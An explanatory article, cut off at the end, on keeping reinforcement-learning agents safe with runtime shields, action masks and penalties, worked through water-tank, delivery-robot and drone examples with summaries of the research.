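# Runtime shields and action masking versus learned safety penalties

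## Two ways to keep a learning agent from forbidden actions

Runtime shields, action masks and safety penalties are ways to keep a reinforcement-learning agent from taking actions its designers have forbidden. A shield or mask operates outside the agent and blocks a forbidden action, or replaces it with a permitted one, before it takes effect. A safety penalty reduces the agent's reward during training whenever it breaks a rule, so over many attempts the agent learns to avoid the actions that led to the violation. Engineers often combine the two approaches.

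### The learning loop

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning for problems that require a sequence of decisions. At each step a program, the agent, observes the state of its environment and picks an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a number, the reward. The agent's rule for picking an action in each state is called its policy, and is usually a neural network. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, states the goal as choosing the policy with the largest expected sum of rewards. Most versions of that goal discount future rewards by multiplying a reward *t* steps ahead by γ^t, where γ is between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts about 35% as much as the same reward now.

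The standard mathematical model of such a task is the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and the rewards. The agent usually starts without knowing the probabilities, so it has to try actions to find out what they do. Researchers call this exploration, in contrast to exploitation, which means using the best action known so far. A common method of exploring is to act at random occasionally. For example, the agents in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explore with a probability of 5% at each step.

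Safety problems start when an agent tries actions at random. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test environments, describes the safe exploration problem, in which an agent should respect the safety rules while it learns, even though it does not yet understand its environment and cannot predict what its actions will do. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a survey article in *Communications of the ACM*, points out that an agent may still choose an unsafe action when it acts on its best current knowledge instead of exploring, even after training with penalties.

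### Penalise or restrict

A violation is an event in which the executed behaviour breaks the stated safety rule. Let *v_t* be 1 if a violation happens at step *t* and 0 otherwise. Training with a safety penalty then means solving

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\,(r_t - \lambda\, v_t)\Big],$$

where π is the policy, *r_t* the reward and λ the penalty weight, that is, the price of one violation in units of reward. Every action stays available to the agent. External enforcement leaves the reward as it was and narrows the choice:

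$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, r_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to } a_t \in A_{\text{safe}}(s_t) \text{ at every step } t.$$

Here *A*_safe(*s*) is the set of actions that the enforcement permits in state *s*. An action belongs in this set only if some way of staying safe remains afterwards. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a car speeding towards a cliff. The car has broken no rule yet, but beyond a certain point no braking will save it, so the enforcement must slow it long before the edge. The paper's shield is a mechanism that engineers compute in advance from a formal safety rule and a simplified model of the environment.

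A small example shows how the two formulas differ. Suppose a delivery robot earns a reward of 1 by the long route and 1.5 by a shortcut, and 2% of shortcut trips end in a collision. With a collision penalty of 10, the expected penalty for the shortcut is 0.02 × 10 = 0.2 per trip. That is less than the 0.5 it gains, so the best policy takes the shortcut and collides about once in fifty trips. The agent is optimizing correctly, but the designer set the penalty too low. With a penalty of 30, the expected penalty is 0.6, and the long route is better by 0.1. The two routes are equally good at a penalty of 25.

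The designer can make this calculation because the example gives the 2% collision risk, but the robot has to estimate that risk from trips. There is a 36% chance (0.98 to the fiftieth power) that it makes fifty trips through the shortcut without a collision and sees only the extra reward. Even when collisions occur, learning can be slow. At a penalty of 30, the shortcut is worse by only 0.1 per trip on average, while a single collision changes the total by 30. The standard error of the average falls to 0.1 only after about 1,760 trips, some 35 of them with collisions. At a penalty of 300, the standard error falls to the size of the shortcut's disadvantage after about 58 trips, with about one collision on average. The robot still needs collisions to learn from, whereas a correct shield that tolerates no risk blocks the shortcut on every trip, including the first.

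Theory supports setting the penalty very high, up to a point. In *Safe Value Functions*, Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) proved that, in systems without randomness, any penalty above some finite threshold makes every optimal policy avoid failure wherever failure is avoidable and earn as much as any safe policy can. Their proof assumes that once failure is inevitable, it arrives within some maximum number of steps *T*. The threshold contains the factor 1/γ^T, where γ is the discount factor, because the agent gives less weight to later penalties. With γ = 0.9, that factor is about 8 if *T* is 20 and about 194 if *T* is 50. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) obtains a similar result by comparing values. An agent that stays safe forever collects at least *r*_min/(1 − γ), where *r*_min is the smallest reward per step, so the penalty must push the value of every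 unsafe action below that figure.

These theorems apply to the optimal policy, not to an agent that is still learning or one whose neural network only approximates the right values. Massiani and colleagues also warn that very large penalties can cause poor exploration and numerical instability. Pham, De Magistris and colleagues (2018), in *Constrained Exploration and Recovery from Experience Shaping*, describe a machine that must reach a target among obstacles, where low collision penalties can produce reckless movement and high ones can discourage exploration. Massiani and colleagues also cite evidence in favour of penalties. In a benchmark on Safety Gym, a suite of simulated robot tasks, penalty methods found policies that met the constraints and outperformed a more elaborate constrained algorithm.

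Careful learning reduces failures but doesn't necessarily eliminate them. In an experiment from *On exploration requirements for learning safety constraints* (2021), an agent began with a cautious estimate of which actions were allowed and widened it from experience. After twenty episodes and 196 samples, its policy was safe in nearly every state where safety was possible. By then it had entered the failure set four times, most recently in episode 15.

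A shield's record of no violations also depends on its model being correct. If the model marks a dangerous state as harmless, the shield offers no protection there. This matters most when the model is estimated from data. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes, for comparison, a shield computed from plain estimates of the transition probabilities. An agent using this shield often earns high reward, but the shield carries no guarantee and can permit unsafe behaviour. In the robot's case, an estimate based on fifty lucky trips would put the risk at zero, and the resulting shield would let the robot proceed.

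### Penalty weights that adjust themselves

Setting λ by hand is awkward, so many algorithms adjust it during training. The designer sets a limit *d* on the expected cost, such as the expected number of violations, and the algorithm looks for the policy with the highest reward within that limit. This problem is called a constrained MDP. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual procedure, which alternates between two updates. The first improves the policy using the current λ. The second raises λ, now called a Lagrange multiplier, if the expected cost exceeds *d* and lowers it, but never below zero, if the cost is under *d*.

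If the robot has a limit of 0.01 collisions per trip and λ starts at zero, it takes the shortcut at first. Its collision rate of 0.02 exceeds the limit, so λ rises. Once λ passes 25, the long route becomes the better choice, the collision rate drops to zero, and λ falls until the shortcut is the better choice again. The best policy under this limit takes the shortcut on half of all trips, for an average gain of 0.25. No fixed penalty makes that policy the only optimal one. The robot should always take the shortcut if the penalty is below 25 and never if it is above 25. At exactly 25, every mixture of the two routes is equally good, including always taking the shortcut. Massiani and colleagues work through a case of the same form and conclude that penalties alone are poorly suited to tasks with a permitted level of risk.

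Much current work tries to reduce this back-and-forth. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes making the multiplier respond more smoothly. It also points out that one simpler remedy keeps the penalty at zero until the average cost has passed the limit, so the correction can lag behind changes in the policy.

A strict shield can also be too restrictive when some risk is permitted. *ProSh* (2025) gives a small example in which the best policy within the permitted level of risk takes a risky action half the time. A classic shield always blocks that action, so the agent can't follow the best policy.

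Constrained algorithms of this kind belong with penalties on the learned side. The agent can still take any action during training, and the limit applies to an average over all the states it may visit, so particular states are left unprotected. In *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022) group both methods under "soft constraints" and credit them with the considerable advantage of not needing an explicit model of the environment. Where no such model exists and an unsafe action does little damage, that advantage may well be reason enough to choose one of them.

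### Masking, replacement and projection

External enforcement can act on a choice in several ways, which a steering example helps distinguish. A vehicle's steering dial runs from −30 to +30 degrees, but the vehicle is in a narrow passage where only −10 to +10 is safe. The policy picks +24.

- Projection executes the nearest safe action, which is +10.
- Replacement executes some other safe action, which need not be close to +24. It may be a fixed fail-safe, such as steering straight ahead, or a random draw from the safe arc.
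- Masking acts before the choice, so that the policy can only select from the safe arc. Krasowski and colleagues do this on a continuous scale by squeezing the full range into the safe one: +24 becomes +8, and +9, which was safe to begin with, becomes +3.

Masking is simpler when the actions form a short list. Suppose turning right is forbidden, and the policy gives left a probability of 0.2, straight on 0.3 and right 0.5. The mask sets the probability of right to zero and divides the other two by their sum, which gives 0.4 for left and 0.6 for straight on.

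A pre-shield supplies the list of safe actions before the agent chooses, as a mask requires. A post-shield checks the agent's choice afterwards and replaces or projects it if it is unsafe; in continuous control, engineers usually call this a safety filter. A pre-shield leaves the final decision among safe actions to the agent, but it needs a learning algorithm that accepts a list of forbidden actions. A post-shield works even with a trained policy that won't be retrained. Alshiekh and colleagues suggest a compromise in which the agent ranks several actions and the shield executes the highest-ranked safe one.

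The type of correction also affects which actions the agent tries. Projection concentrates trials at the edges of the safe arc, here −10 and +10. A fixed fail-safe concentrates them on one action, while random replacement spreads them evenly over the arc.

### What the agent stores after a correction

When a post-shield intervenes, the environment receives a different action from the one the agent chose. Training needs a learning record, a stored pair of action and reward, and it is no longer obvious which action to store. Krasowski and colleagues distinguish four options, which they name naive, adaption penalty, safe action and both. Suppose the robot chooses the shortcut, the shield sends it by the long route instead, which earns a reward of 1, and the designer deducts 0.5 for every correction.

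| Learning record | Stored action and reward | What the record implies about the shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen action, reward received (naive) | shortcut, 1 | It pays as well as the long route |
| Chosen action, penalty added (adaption penalty) | shortcut, 0.5 | It pays less than the long route |
| Executed action, its reward (safe action) | long route, 1 | Nothing |
| Penalised and executed actions together (both) | shortcut, 0.5, and long route, 1 | It pays less than the long route |

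In the second and fourth rows, the deduction applies to a proposed action that the shield has already blocked. The robot can therefore learn to avoid the shortcut without a single collision, which is not possible with an ordinary safety penalty. Alshiekh and colleagues still keep the shield running after training, because nothing guarantees that the final policy is free of unsafe actions. There is even more reason to keep it with the naive record, because the robot loses no reward for choosing the shortcut as long as the shield corrects it, so a policy that looks optimal can include unsafe choices.

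Advice differs on which record to use. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* recommends tying the reward to the executed action, since a post-shield otherwise breaks the link between an action and its result. Krasowski and colleagues think this suits off-policy algorithms, which can learn from actions the current policy did not choose, better than on-policy algorithms, which assume that their data came from the current policy. In their quadrotor tests, the penalised record did best. A mask over a list of actions removes the problem, because the chosen action is always the executed one. However, it also leaves the robot's memory with no information about the shortcut.

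### Four questions for every case

The same four questions apply to a valve on a water tank and to a language-model agent with access to a computer.

1. What does the method guarantee, and on what assumptions? The answer may be that no violation can occur, that violations stay below a stated probability, or only that they become rarer with training. An absolute guarantee still depends on the model and on the wording of the safety rule.
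2. What does the learner find out about the blocked actions? That depends on the learning record, and on whether the agent ever gets to propose such an action.
3. What happens when someone removes the enforcement? As far as a robot with the naive record has learned, the shortcut is as good as the long route, and it may take it on the first unshielded trip.
4. What does the method cost in reward and in computation? A strict shield gives up the extra 0.5 on all the trips that would have ended well, 98 in every 100. Computing it can be expensive too: *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* reports methods that handle billions of states, and adds that real applications may demand far more.

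## How a shield is computed for a water tank

Alshiekh and colleagues illustrate their method with a hot-water tank, which is simple enough to work through by hand. The tank holds 100 litres. Between 1 and 2 litres a second flow in when the inflow valve is open, and none when it is closed. Between 0 and 1 litre a second flows out. The energy used to heat the water depends on the water level in a way that the designers don't know. The agent has to learn when to open and close the valve to minimise that energy use. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and after the valve opens or closes, it must stay in that position for at least three seconds to limit wear.

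Overflow depends on how much water can enter and leave the tank, and the designers know those ranges in advance. The shield uses these ranges and not the energy curve, which the agent can only discover by trial.

### The rule and the model

Linear temporal logic is a notation for rules about sequences of events. Its symbol G means "at every step" and X means "at the next step". With one step per second, the tank's rule is

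$$\begin{aligned}
&G(\text{level} > 0)\;\wedge\; G(\text{level} < 100)\\
\wedge\;& G\big((\text{open} \wedge X\,\text{close}) \rightarrow XX\,\text{close} \wedge XXX\,\text{close}\big)\\
\wedge\;& G\big((\text{close} \wedge X\,\text{open}) \rightarrow XX\,\text{open} \wedge XXX\,\text{open}\big).
\end{aligned}$$

The top line requires the level to stay between 0 and 100 litres. Under the middle line, if the valve is open now and closed a second from now, it must also be closed two and three seconds from now. The bottom line is the same condition for opening.

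Software translates the formula into an automaton, a diagram of states and arrows that tracks the tank step by step and enters an error state as soon as something breaks the rule. The automaton has to track the valve's setting and how many more seconds the valve must hold it (two, one or none), which makes six combinations.

The shield also needs an abstraction, a simplified model of how the water level changes. With the valve open, the level changes by between 0 and +2 litres a second (1 in and 1 out at one extreme, 2 in and 0 out at the other). With the valve closed, it changes by between −1 and 0. The abstraction leaves out probabilities and energy consumption. It must be conservative, meaning that it allows every sequence of levels the real tank can produce. It may also allow sequences that never occur, which makes the shield stricter than necessary but no less safe. Alshiekh and colleagues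 label levels below 1 and above 99 separately from the levels between, so their shield has a margin of one litre at each end.

### Working backwards from a violation

Combining the rule automaton with the abstraction gives a game of 602 states, which matches six valve conditions times 100 water levels, plus one state for all violations and one for all departures from the abstraction. The system chooses whether to open or close the valve, and an imaginary opponent chooses how much water flows, within the permitted ranges. The system wins if no violation ever happens. This is a safety game, and its winning region is the set of states from which the system can always win.

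The algorithm finds the winning region by working backwards from the violations, which it marks as dangerous. According to *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, each round then marks every state in which, whatever the system does, the opponent can move to a state already marked. The algorithm stops when a round marks no new states, and its running time grows in proportion to the size of the game.

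For overflow, the danger list begins with levels above 99. The next round adds every state in which the valve must stay open for one more second and the level is above 97, since that second can add 2 litres. The round after that adds levels above 95 with two more seconds to go. A valve that opens at 94 litres can be in exactly that position a second later, with 96 litres in the tank and two seconds still to run, so the shield must not let it open. From 93, the worst case is 95, then 97, then 99:

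$$93 + 3 \times 2 = 99.$$

The lower limit is 4 litres because the valve, once closed, stays closed for three seconds, during which up to 3 litres can drain away, leaving 4 − 3 × 1 = 1 litre. Below 4 litres, an open valve must therefore stay open. The two margins differ because the tank can fill twice as fast as it can drain.

The same arithmetic, applied to a single second, shows how long a valve that is free to switch may keep its current setting. Together these limits give the complete list of allowed actions for levels from 1 to 99 litres:

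| Valve now | May be open for the next second | May be closed for the next second |
|---|---|---|
| Closed, free to switch | at 93 litres or below | at 2 litres or above |
| Open, free to switch | at 97 litres or below | at 4 litres or above |
| Closed, hold time still running | no | yes |
| Open, hold time still running | yes | no |

Either a pre-shield or a post-shield can use this list. When the valve is free to switch and the level is between 4 and 93 litres, both actions are available and the agent can look for the cheapest levels without interference from the shield. Computing the shield took less than a second for this tank, but two similar tanks on a shared supply would need a game with several hundred thousand states.

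### What the proofs establish

Alshiekh and colleagues prove by induction that the shield is correct. From any state in the winning region, at least one action leads to another winning state whatever the water does, and the shield allows only such actions. The tank therefore stays in the region from one second to the next, and there is always an allowed action. The proof doesn't depend on the agent, so it holds for an untrained network as well as a good policy, as long as the shield remains in place. It does rely on the abstraction, so a violation can still happen, but only after the tank does something the abstraction excludes.

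The second result is minimal interference, meaning that the shield blocks an action only if it has to. For every blocked action, it is possible to construct an alternative environment that fits the abstraction and everything observed so far, and that gives positive probability to each outcome the abstraction permits. In this environment, the blocked action creates a risk of violation that no later action can remove, so any shield computed from the same abstraction would have to block it too.

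If the supply never delivers more than 1.5 litres a second, opening the valve at 94 litres is harmless, because the level can reach at most 98.5. The shield still blocks it, though a shield with a better abstraction might not. The shield also treats a one-in-a-billion surge the same as an everyday one, while probabilistic shields are more lenient about rare surges.

The tank and its shield together form another MDP, so any learning algorithm that provably finds the best policy in an ordinary MDP also finds the best policy the shield allows here. This convergence result requires the agent to see the shield's state. If the agent sees only the water level, choosing "close" at 50 litres sometimes closes the valve and sometimes doesn't, depending on a timer it can't see. Alshiekh and colleagues drop this requirement only for rules that need no memory of earlier steps, and only if the latest observation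 determines the abstraction's state.

They also say that an advantage of post-shields is that the agent needs no information about the shield. On this tank, an agent without that information would be just as safe, but the convergence result would not apply to it. That result also requires the shield's way of correcting actions to stay the same over time. It extends an existing convergence proof to the shielded case, so it offers nothing new for deep neural networks, which generally lack such a proof.

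### Testing the assumptions

The first assumption is that the real tank behaves as the abstraction describes. Suppose a second pump raises the inflow to 3 litres a second. The shield still lets the agent open the valve at 93 litres. If no water flows out, the level reaches 96 after one second, 99 after two and 102 after three, which is 2 litres more than the tank can hold. The algorithm solved the game correctly for the lower inflow in the abstraction, but at 3 litres a second the limit should have been 99 − 3 × 3 = 90.

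The rule must also cover everything that matters. An agent that switches the valve every three seconds all day satisfies the formula but still wears the valve out. A rule can also demand too much. With a hold time of 50 seconds, a single opening could add 100 litres, so opening the valve would be unsafe at any level. If the valve never opens, the tank can run dry, so no shield exists for this rule. For such cases, *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* advises relaxing the safety requirements if possible.

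The shield also depends on accurate sensing. The three labels are enough to check the rule, but limits such as 4 and 93 require a reading of the level itself. A gauge that reads 3 litres low shows 93 when the tank holds 96, and three seconds of full inflow then bring it to 102. If the designers know that the gauge is never off by more than 3 litres, they can move the limits to 7 and 90. Errors without a known bound are harder to handle. For example, a shield designed to keep a system out of every state marked "collision" can still fail if the vision system doesn't recognize an obstacle.

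Actuators can fail as well. If the valve sticks open at 97 litres, the command to close it has no effect, and the level can reach 101 litres two seconds later. Adding a sticking valve to the worst-case model doesn't help, because the imaginary opponent could then jam the valve at any time, and the winning region would be empty. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* argues that assuming such parts never fail is too optimistic and assuming they always fail is too pessimistic to be useful. It suggests giving failures a probability instead.

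Finally, the tank has to start in the winning region. Suppose someone switches the shield on when the tank holds 98 litres and the valve opened one second ago. Keeping the valve open for the remaining two seconds could bring the level to 102 litres, and closing it now would break the hold rule. The shield then has no allowed action, so the designers need to choose a fallback in advance. For this tank, it makes sense to close the valve and accept the wear.

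### Why a wrong model counts as a win

The system wins the game if the water level changes in a way the abstraction excludes. The opponent can pick any reading, including a jump from 50 litres to 100 in one second. If that counted as a loss for the system, the opponent could force a loss from every state, so the winning region would be empty and no shield could be computed. Counting it as a win makes impossible moves useless to the opponent, so the calculation can focus on tanks that conform to the abstraction.

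When the real tank makes a move that the abstraction rules out, the shield of Alshiekh and colleagues enters a "paradise state", in which the system has already won. Every action from there counts as winning, so a pre-shield built this way allows all of them. With the second pump running, the gauge rises from 93 litres to 96 in the first second after the valve opens, although the abstraction allows at most 95. If the shield receives readings to the nearest litre, it then enters the paradise state and stops restricting the agent, two seconds before the tank reaches 102. If it receives only the three coarse labels, it would not detect the mismatch until the level had passed 99.

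### Checking the model at run time

A program can check for evidence such as the reading of 96. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods* (Fulton and Platzer, 2018) uses two monitors. The controller monitor, like a shield, tests whether the agent's chosen action is allowed. The model monitor tests whether the model permits the last observed change. On the tank, it would accept a rise of 0 to 2 litres in any second with the valve open, and would raise an alarm at 96. The designers describe the system with differential equations, prove the rule with a theorem prover, and use a tool to derive both monitors from the verified model. *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* (2020) names the use of both monitors as a difference from its own approach.

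After the alarm, the basic algorithm lets the agent choose any action, because the restrictions came from a model that has just proved wrong. This freedom could help on the tank, since closing the valve at 96 litres breaks the hold rule but prevents the spill. However, the agent isn't required to close it. A variant of the algorithm rewards the agent for returning to states that the model describes.

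Fulton and Platzer tested the method in a cruise-control simulation, using Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the long-term value of each action in each state. They evaluated the policies from 12,848 starting positions, excluding any from which even full braking would end in a crash. With a correct model and 100,000 training steps, the ordinary policy crashed from 10,492 of these positions and the monitored policy from none. But the monitored policy worked poorly as a cruise control. It lost track of the car in front from 12,375 positions and followed it steadily from only 473, which was still more than the ordinary policy's 72.

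A further test added a disturbance that the model did not include, shifting the relative position of the cars by two units with a probability of 5%. The monitored policy crashed from 5 positions, compared with 10,561 for the ordinary policy. The safety theorem doesn't apply to this test, so the small number of crashes is only an experimental result. Rewarding the agent for returning to modelled states reduced crashes modestly, from 3 to 2 at a disturbance probability of 5% and from 41 to 34 at 50%.

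A designer who is unsure of the model can also start with several. The method in *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (Fulton and Platzer, 2019) allows only actions that are safe under every candidate model, and drops a candidate when an observation contradicts it. Suppose the tank's supply delivers either exactly 2 or exactly 3 litres a second. The limit for opening the valve starts at 90 litres, which is safe in both cases. An inflow of 3 would raise the level by at least 2 litres a second, because at most 1 litre flows out. If the level rises by only 1.5 litres in a second, the inflow must be 2, and the limit moves up to 93 litres.

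On a cruise-control task with an unknown error in the car's acceleration, this method had no crashes over 1,000 training episodes, compared with 204 for the 2018 method. The guarantee holds only if the true model is among the candidates. For example, if the supply delivers 4 litres a second, opening the valve at 90 can bring the level to 102. Observations may eventually eliminate both candidates, and the algorithm as written then permits every action because it has no models left to check them against.

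*Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the list of candidates with numerical bounds that tighten as measurements come in. For the tank, the designers would prove once that opening the valve is safe up to 99 − 3*q* litres, where *q* is any upper bound on the inflow. Suppose the inflow is constant but unknown, and the flow meter's error is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.3 litres a second. If the designers accept a one-in-a-million chance that the bound is wrong, a single reading of 2.0 gives a bound of about 3.4 and a limit of 88 litres. A hundred readings that average 2.0 give a bound of about 2.14 and a limit of 92 litres.

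Each of these inferences uses up part of a safety budget, the total probability of failure that the designers are willing to accept. The component that decides which readings to combine has no access to their values, and the shield does not reuse a reading at a later control step. Otherwise the agent could select readings that happen to be favorable and get a bound that is too low. Because the bounds change over time, Feng and colleagues include the bounds, the history and the remaining budget in the state. This makes the combined process an MDP again, which satisfies the condition for convergence.

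Under their theorem, a run stays safe with a probability of at least one minus the budget if the starting state is safe, the initial bounds are correct, and the environment matches the model's form and its description of the measurement noise. The budget doesn't cover errors in the model's form. For example, if the second pump starts only after the hundred readings, the inflow is no longer constant, and opening the valve at 92 can bring the level to 101.

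In four simulated case studies, unshielded agents crashed between 94 and 987 times on average during training, while shielded agents never crashed. Measurement also recovered much of the reward lost under a cautious fixed shield. A train carrying goods over a hill earned a reward of 8.3 without a shield, 7.0 with the adaptive shield and 5.5 with measurement switched off. A robot looking for a bridge at night learned to cross the river only when the shield could use its observations. The shield added at most 15% to the computation during training.

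### Rules about what must eventually happen

The backward calculation starts from a violation, but some requirements are never violated at any particular moment. Suppose the valve must eventually open to let fresh water into the tank. If no water flows out, the valve can stay closed at 50 litres for a week without violating this requirement, because it may still open later. Logicians call such requirements liveness properties, which no finite record of events can show to have failed. To enforce one here, a shield would have to force the valve open at some arbitrary time, when the agent might have been about to open it anyway.

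Adding a deadline solves the problem. "The valve opens at least once an hour" is an ordinary safety rule, since an hour with the valve closed is a violation. Where no deadline makes sense, *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* describes two options. The shield can block only actions that would make the goal unreachable, such as letting a drone's battery run flat before it arrives, and rely on the agent's random exploration to reach the goal. Alternatively, the designers can assign penalties to violations and interventions, and have the shield balance the two.

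The shield can't guarantee some goals. For example, it can't guarantee that a tank holding 10 litres will eventually hold 50, because the level never rises if 1 litre flows in and 1 litre flows out each second.

### The experiments

Alshiekh and colleagues tried their shields on the tank and on four other tasks:

| Task | Safety rule | Time to compute the shield | Result with the shield |
|---|---|---|---|
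| Robot in a 9×9 grid | No collisions; no more than two steps in a row on a bomb | 2 seconds | No violations, faster learning |
| Robot in a 15×9 grid | No collisions with walls or a moving opponent | 0.6 seconds | No violations; best route found in one setting |
| Car driving around a block | No collisions with walls | 2 seconds | No crashes, faster learning |
| Seaquest, an Atari submarine game | Surface before oxygen runs out; don't surface with enough oxygen and no divers on board | Not reported | No violations, similar score |
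| Water tank | The rule above | Under 1 second | Best policy found sooner |

The unshielded car was still crashing at the end of training. On the tank, agents with and without a shield eventually found the best policy, but those with a shield got there much faster. Shields can speed up learning partly because a correction teaches the agent about several actions at once. In the grid worlds, the agent could submit three ranked actions, and if all three were unsafe, it updated its estimates for those three and for the action the shield executed instead.

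The 9×9 grid experiment also included an unshielded agent with a large penalty for unsafe actions. It never reached the maximum reward, while the shielded agent and the unshielded agent with the ordinary penalty both did. It also learned no faster than the other unshielded agent. This is consistent with the concern that high penalties discourage exploration. But this was a single comparison in a small grid, and it didn't test a range of penalty weights, so a better-chosen weight might have worked.

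Penalties did not help in the 15×9 grid either. Only the shielded agent that ranked three actions and received no penalty for corrections found the best route. Penalties did help in the quadrotor tests by Krasowski and colleagues, so the best choice may depend on the task.

None of these experiments tested a shield with a wrong model. The grid-world shields used exact models of their environments. In Seaquest, the agent worked from images of the screen, but the shield took the submarine's depth, its oxygen and the number of divers directly from the simulator.

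## Shields that accept a small risk, for a drone in wind

The tank's shield works because some valve setting always keeps the water within bounds. A delivery drone may not always have an equally safe option. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* describes two experiments in which a drone carries a package across a grid. The first uses a shield that rules out collisions, and the second uses shields that accept a small probability of collision.

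### A hostile second drone

In the first experiment, a second drone tries to ram the delivery drone. The second drone is the opponent in a safety game, as the water flow was in the tank example, so the guarantee covers anything it can do on the grid and doesn't rely on predicting how it will fly. The shield is a pre-shield, paired with a version of the widely used learning algorithm proximal policy optimization (PPO) that accepts action masks.

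The comparison agent has no shield. Both agents earn a reward for delivering the package and lose a little for each step and more for a collision, so the unshielded agent has to learn safety from penalties. Over five runs, it eventually learned to avoid collisions and earned about as much as the shielded agent. The shielded agent never collided and reached that level in a fraction of the time. The shield handles the hard part of this task, which is avoiding the other drone.

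Like any mask, the shield keeps blocked moves out of the agent's experience, so the agent still needs the shield after training. The unshielded agent learned some collision avoidance from colliding during training.

### When every move carries some risk

In the article's example, cells 5A and 5B in a corner of the grid contain buildings. From cell 4A, the drone can fly east into the building at 5A or north to 4B, but a southwest wind may push a northbound drone into 5B. In a safety game the opponent controls the wind, so either move can end in a crash and 4A has no allowed action. A shield can keep the drone out of 4A if it starts elsewhere. But if wind like this blows along every route, the dangerous cells can extend back to the start, so no absolute shield exists.

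A probabilistic shield uses the probability of each outcome instead of the worst case. Let *x*(*s*, *h*) be the lowest probability of reaching a bad state within *h* steps from state *s*. It is 1 if *s* is already bad, and 0 if *s* is not bad and no steps remain. Otherwise,

$$x(s,h)=\min_a \sum_{s'} P(s'\mid s,a)\;x(s',h-1).$$

Here *P*(*s'* | *s*, *a*) is the probability that action *a* leads from *s* to *s'*. The sum is the risk of action *a*, assuming the agent takes the safest actions afterwards. The shield allows *a* if this risk is at most a threshold ε. The calculation starts with one remaining step and works up to *h*, and its running time grows in proportion to the number of states, actions and steps.

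Suppose that the wind displaces the drone 5% of the time, and that the drone is out of danger once it reaches 3B or 4B. With at least two steps remaining, the moves have these risks:

| Move | Risk | Allowed at ε = 0 | Allowed at ε = 0.03 | Allowed at ε = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North from 3A | 0 | yes | yes | yes |
| East from 3A | 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475 | no | no | yes |
| North from 4A | 0.05 | no | no | yes |
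| East from 4A | 1 | no | no | no |

Accepting a small risk helps only if the shield considers a finite number of steps, *h*. With a crash risk of 1 in 1,000 per step, the drone has a 63% chance of crashing within 1,000 steps and is almost certain to crash eventually. Over an unlimited horizon, a probabilistic shield would therefore be almost as strict as an absolute one. Designers can set *h* to the length of the mission, the expected battery life or the time a safety procedure takes.

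A shield with a 5% risk threshold can allow a move that leaves the drone with no allowed moves. For example, a move might have a 1% chance of leading to a cell where every option carries a 50% risk. If all its other outcomes are safe, its total risk is only 0.5%, so the shield allows it. But if the drone ends up in that cell, every move there exceeds the threshold. The designers need a fallback for this case, such as landing, braking or taking the least risky move.

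Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, avoid this problem with a relative limit. Their shield compares each action with the safest one in the same state, and allows it if δ times its risk is no greater than the safest action's risk. With δ = 0.5, an action may be up to twice as risky as the safest one. At least one action always passes. But if the safest action has a 40% risk, the shield also allows one with 80%, and if the safest action has no risk, the shield blocks every action with any risk, however small.

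### The wind experiment

In the second experiment, the drone must deliver its package without hitting a building. Each cell has its own wind direction, and the wind displaces the drone with 5% probability. The shields look 20 steps ahead, with thresholds of 0, 0.03 and 0.05. The reward function is similar to the first experiment's, so the unshielded agent again learns from penalties.

| Agent | Route learned |
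|---|---|
| No shield | Shortest and narrowest, with a relatively high risk of hitting a building |
| ε = 0.05 or 0.03 | Between the buildings, at a slightly greater distance from them |
| ε = 0 | Longest, all the way around the building |

Lower thresholds led to fewer violations, but the zero-risk shield reduced the final reward because of the detour. Agents with a threshold of 0.03 or 0.05 learned faster and earned more reward than both the unshielded agent and the one with the zero-risk shield.

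The shielded agents earned more reward than the unshielded one because the shields removed risky routes from the search. The unshielded agent could take every route the shielded agents could, so its best possible policy must earn at least as much as theirs, but it did not find that policy in training. A longer training run or a different collision penalty might have narrowed the gap, as the experiment used the learning algorithm's default settings on a single grid.

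The article also suggests changing the threshold during training, for example relaxing it as the agent improves. The convergence result described for the tank would then no longer apply, because it requires the shield's restrictions to stay fixed.

### Why a limit at each step does not limit the total

The shield applies its threshold afresh at every step, without counting the risks the drone has already taken, so more than 5% of flights can crash under a threshold of 0.05. If every cell offered a move with a 5% crash risk and a safe way to continue, the shield would allow that move 20 times in a row. The chance of a crash over those 20 moves would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%.

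The article describes a thought experiment in which an agent makes four moves and the total probability of reaching a bad state must not exceed 10%. Action A is harmless. Suppose action B fails 10% of the time, which uses up the whole allowance. If the agent takes B once and survives, designers must choose whether the shield should let it take B again.

| Design | Highest total risk over four moves | Cost |
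|---|---|---|
| Option 1: allow B whenever the limit can still be met from the current state | 1 − 0.9⁴ = 34% | The agent can exceed the limit |
| Option 2: allow B only if the agent has not used it before | 10% | Hard to compute, and tends to be overcautious |
| Option 3: never allow B | 0% | In other environments, can block every action even though safe policies exist |

The drone's shields follow Option 1, which needs no memory. Option 1 extends the rule for absolute shields, which allow any action that leaves a way of staying safe. Ignoring past risks can also be justified, because a drone that has survived a gust is in no more danger than one that never met it. But an operator who has promised that at most one flight in ten will crash needs a limit on the total risk over a flight.

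### A limit on the whole flight

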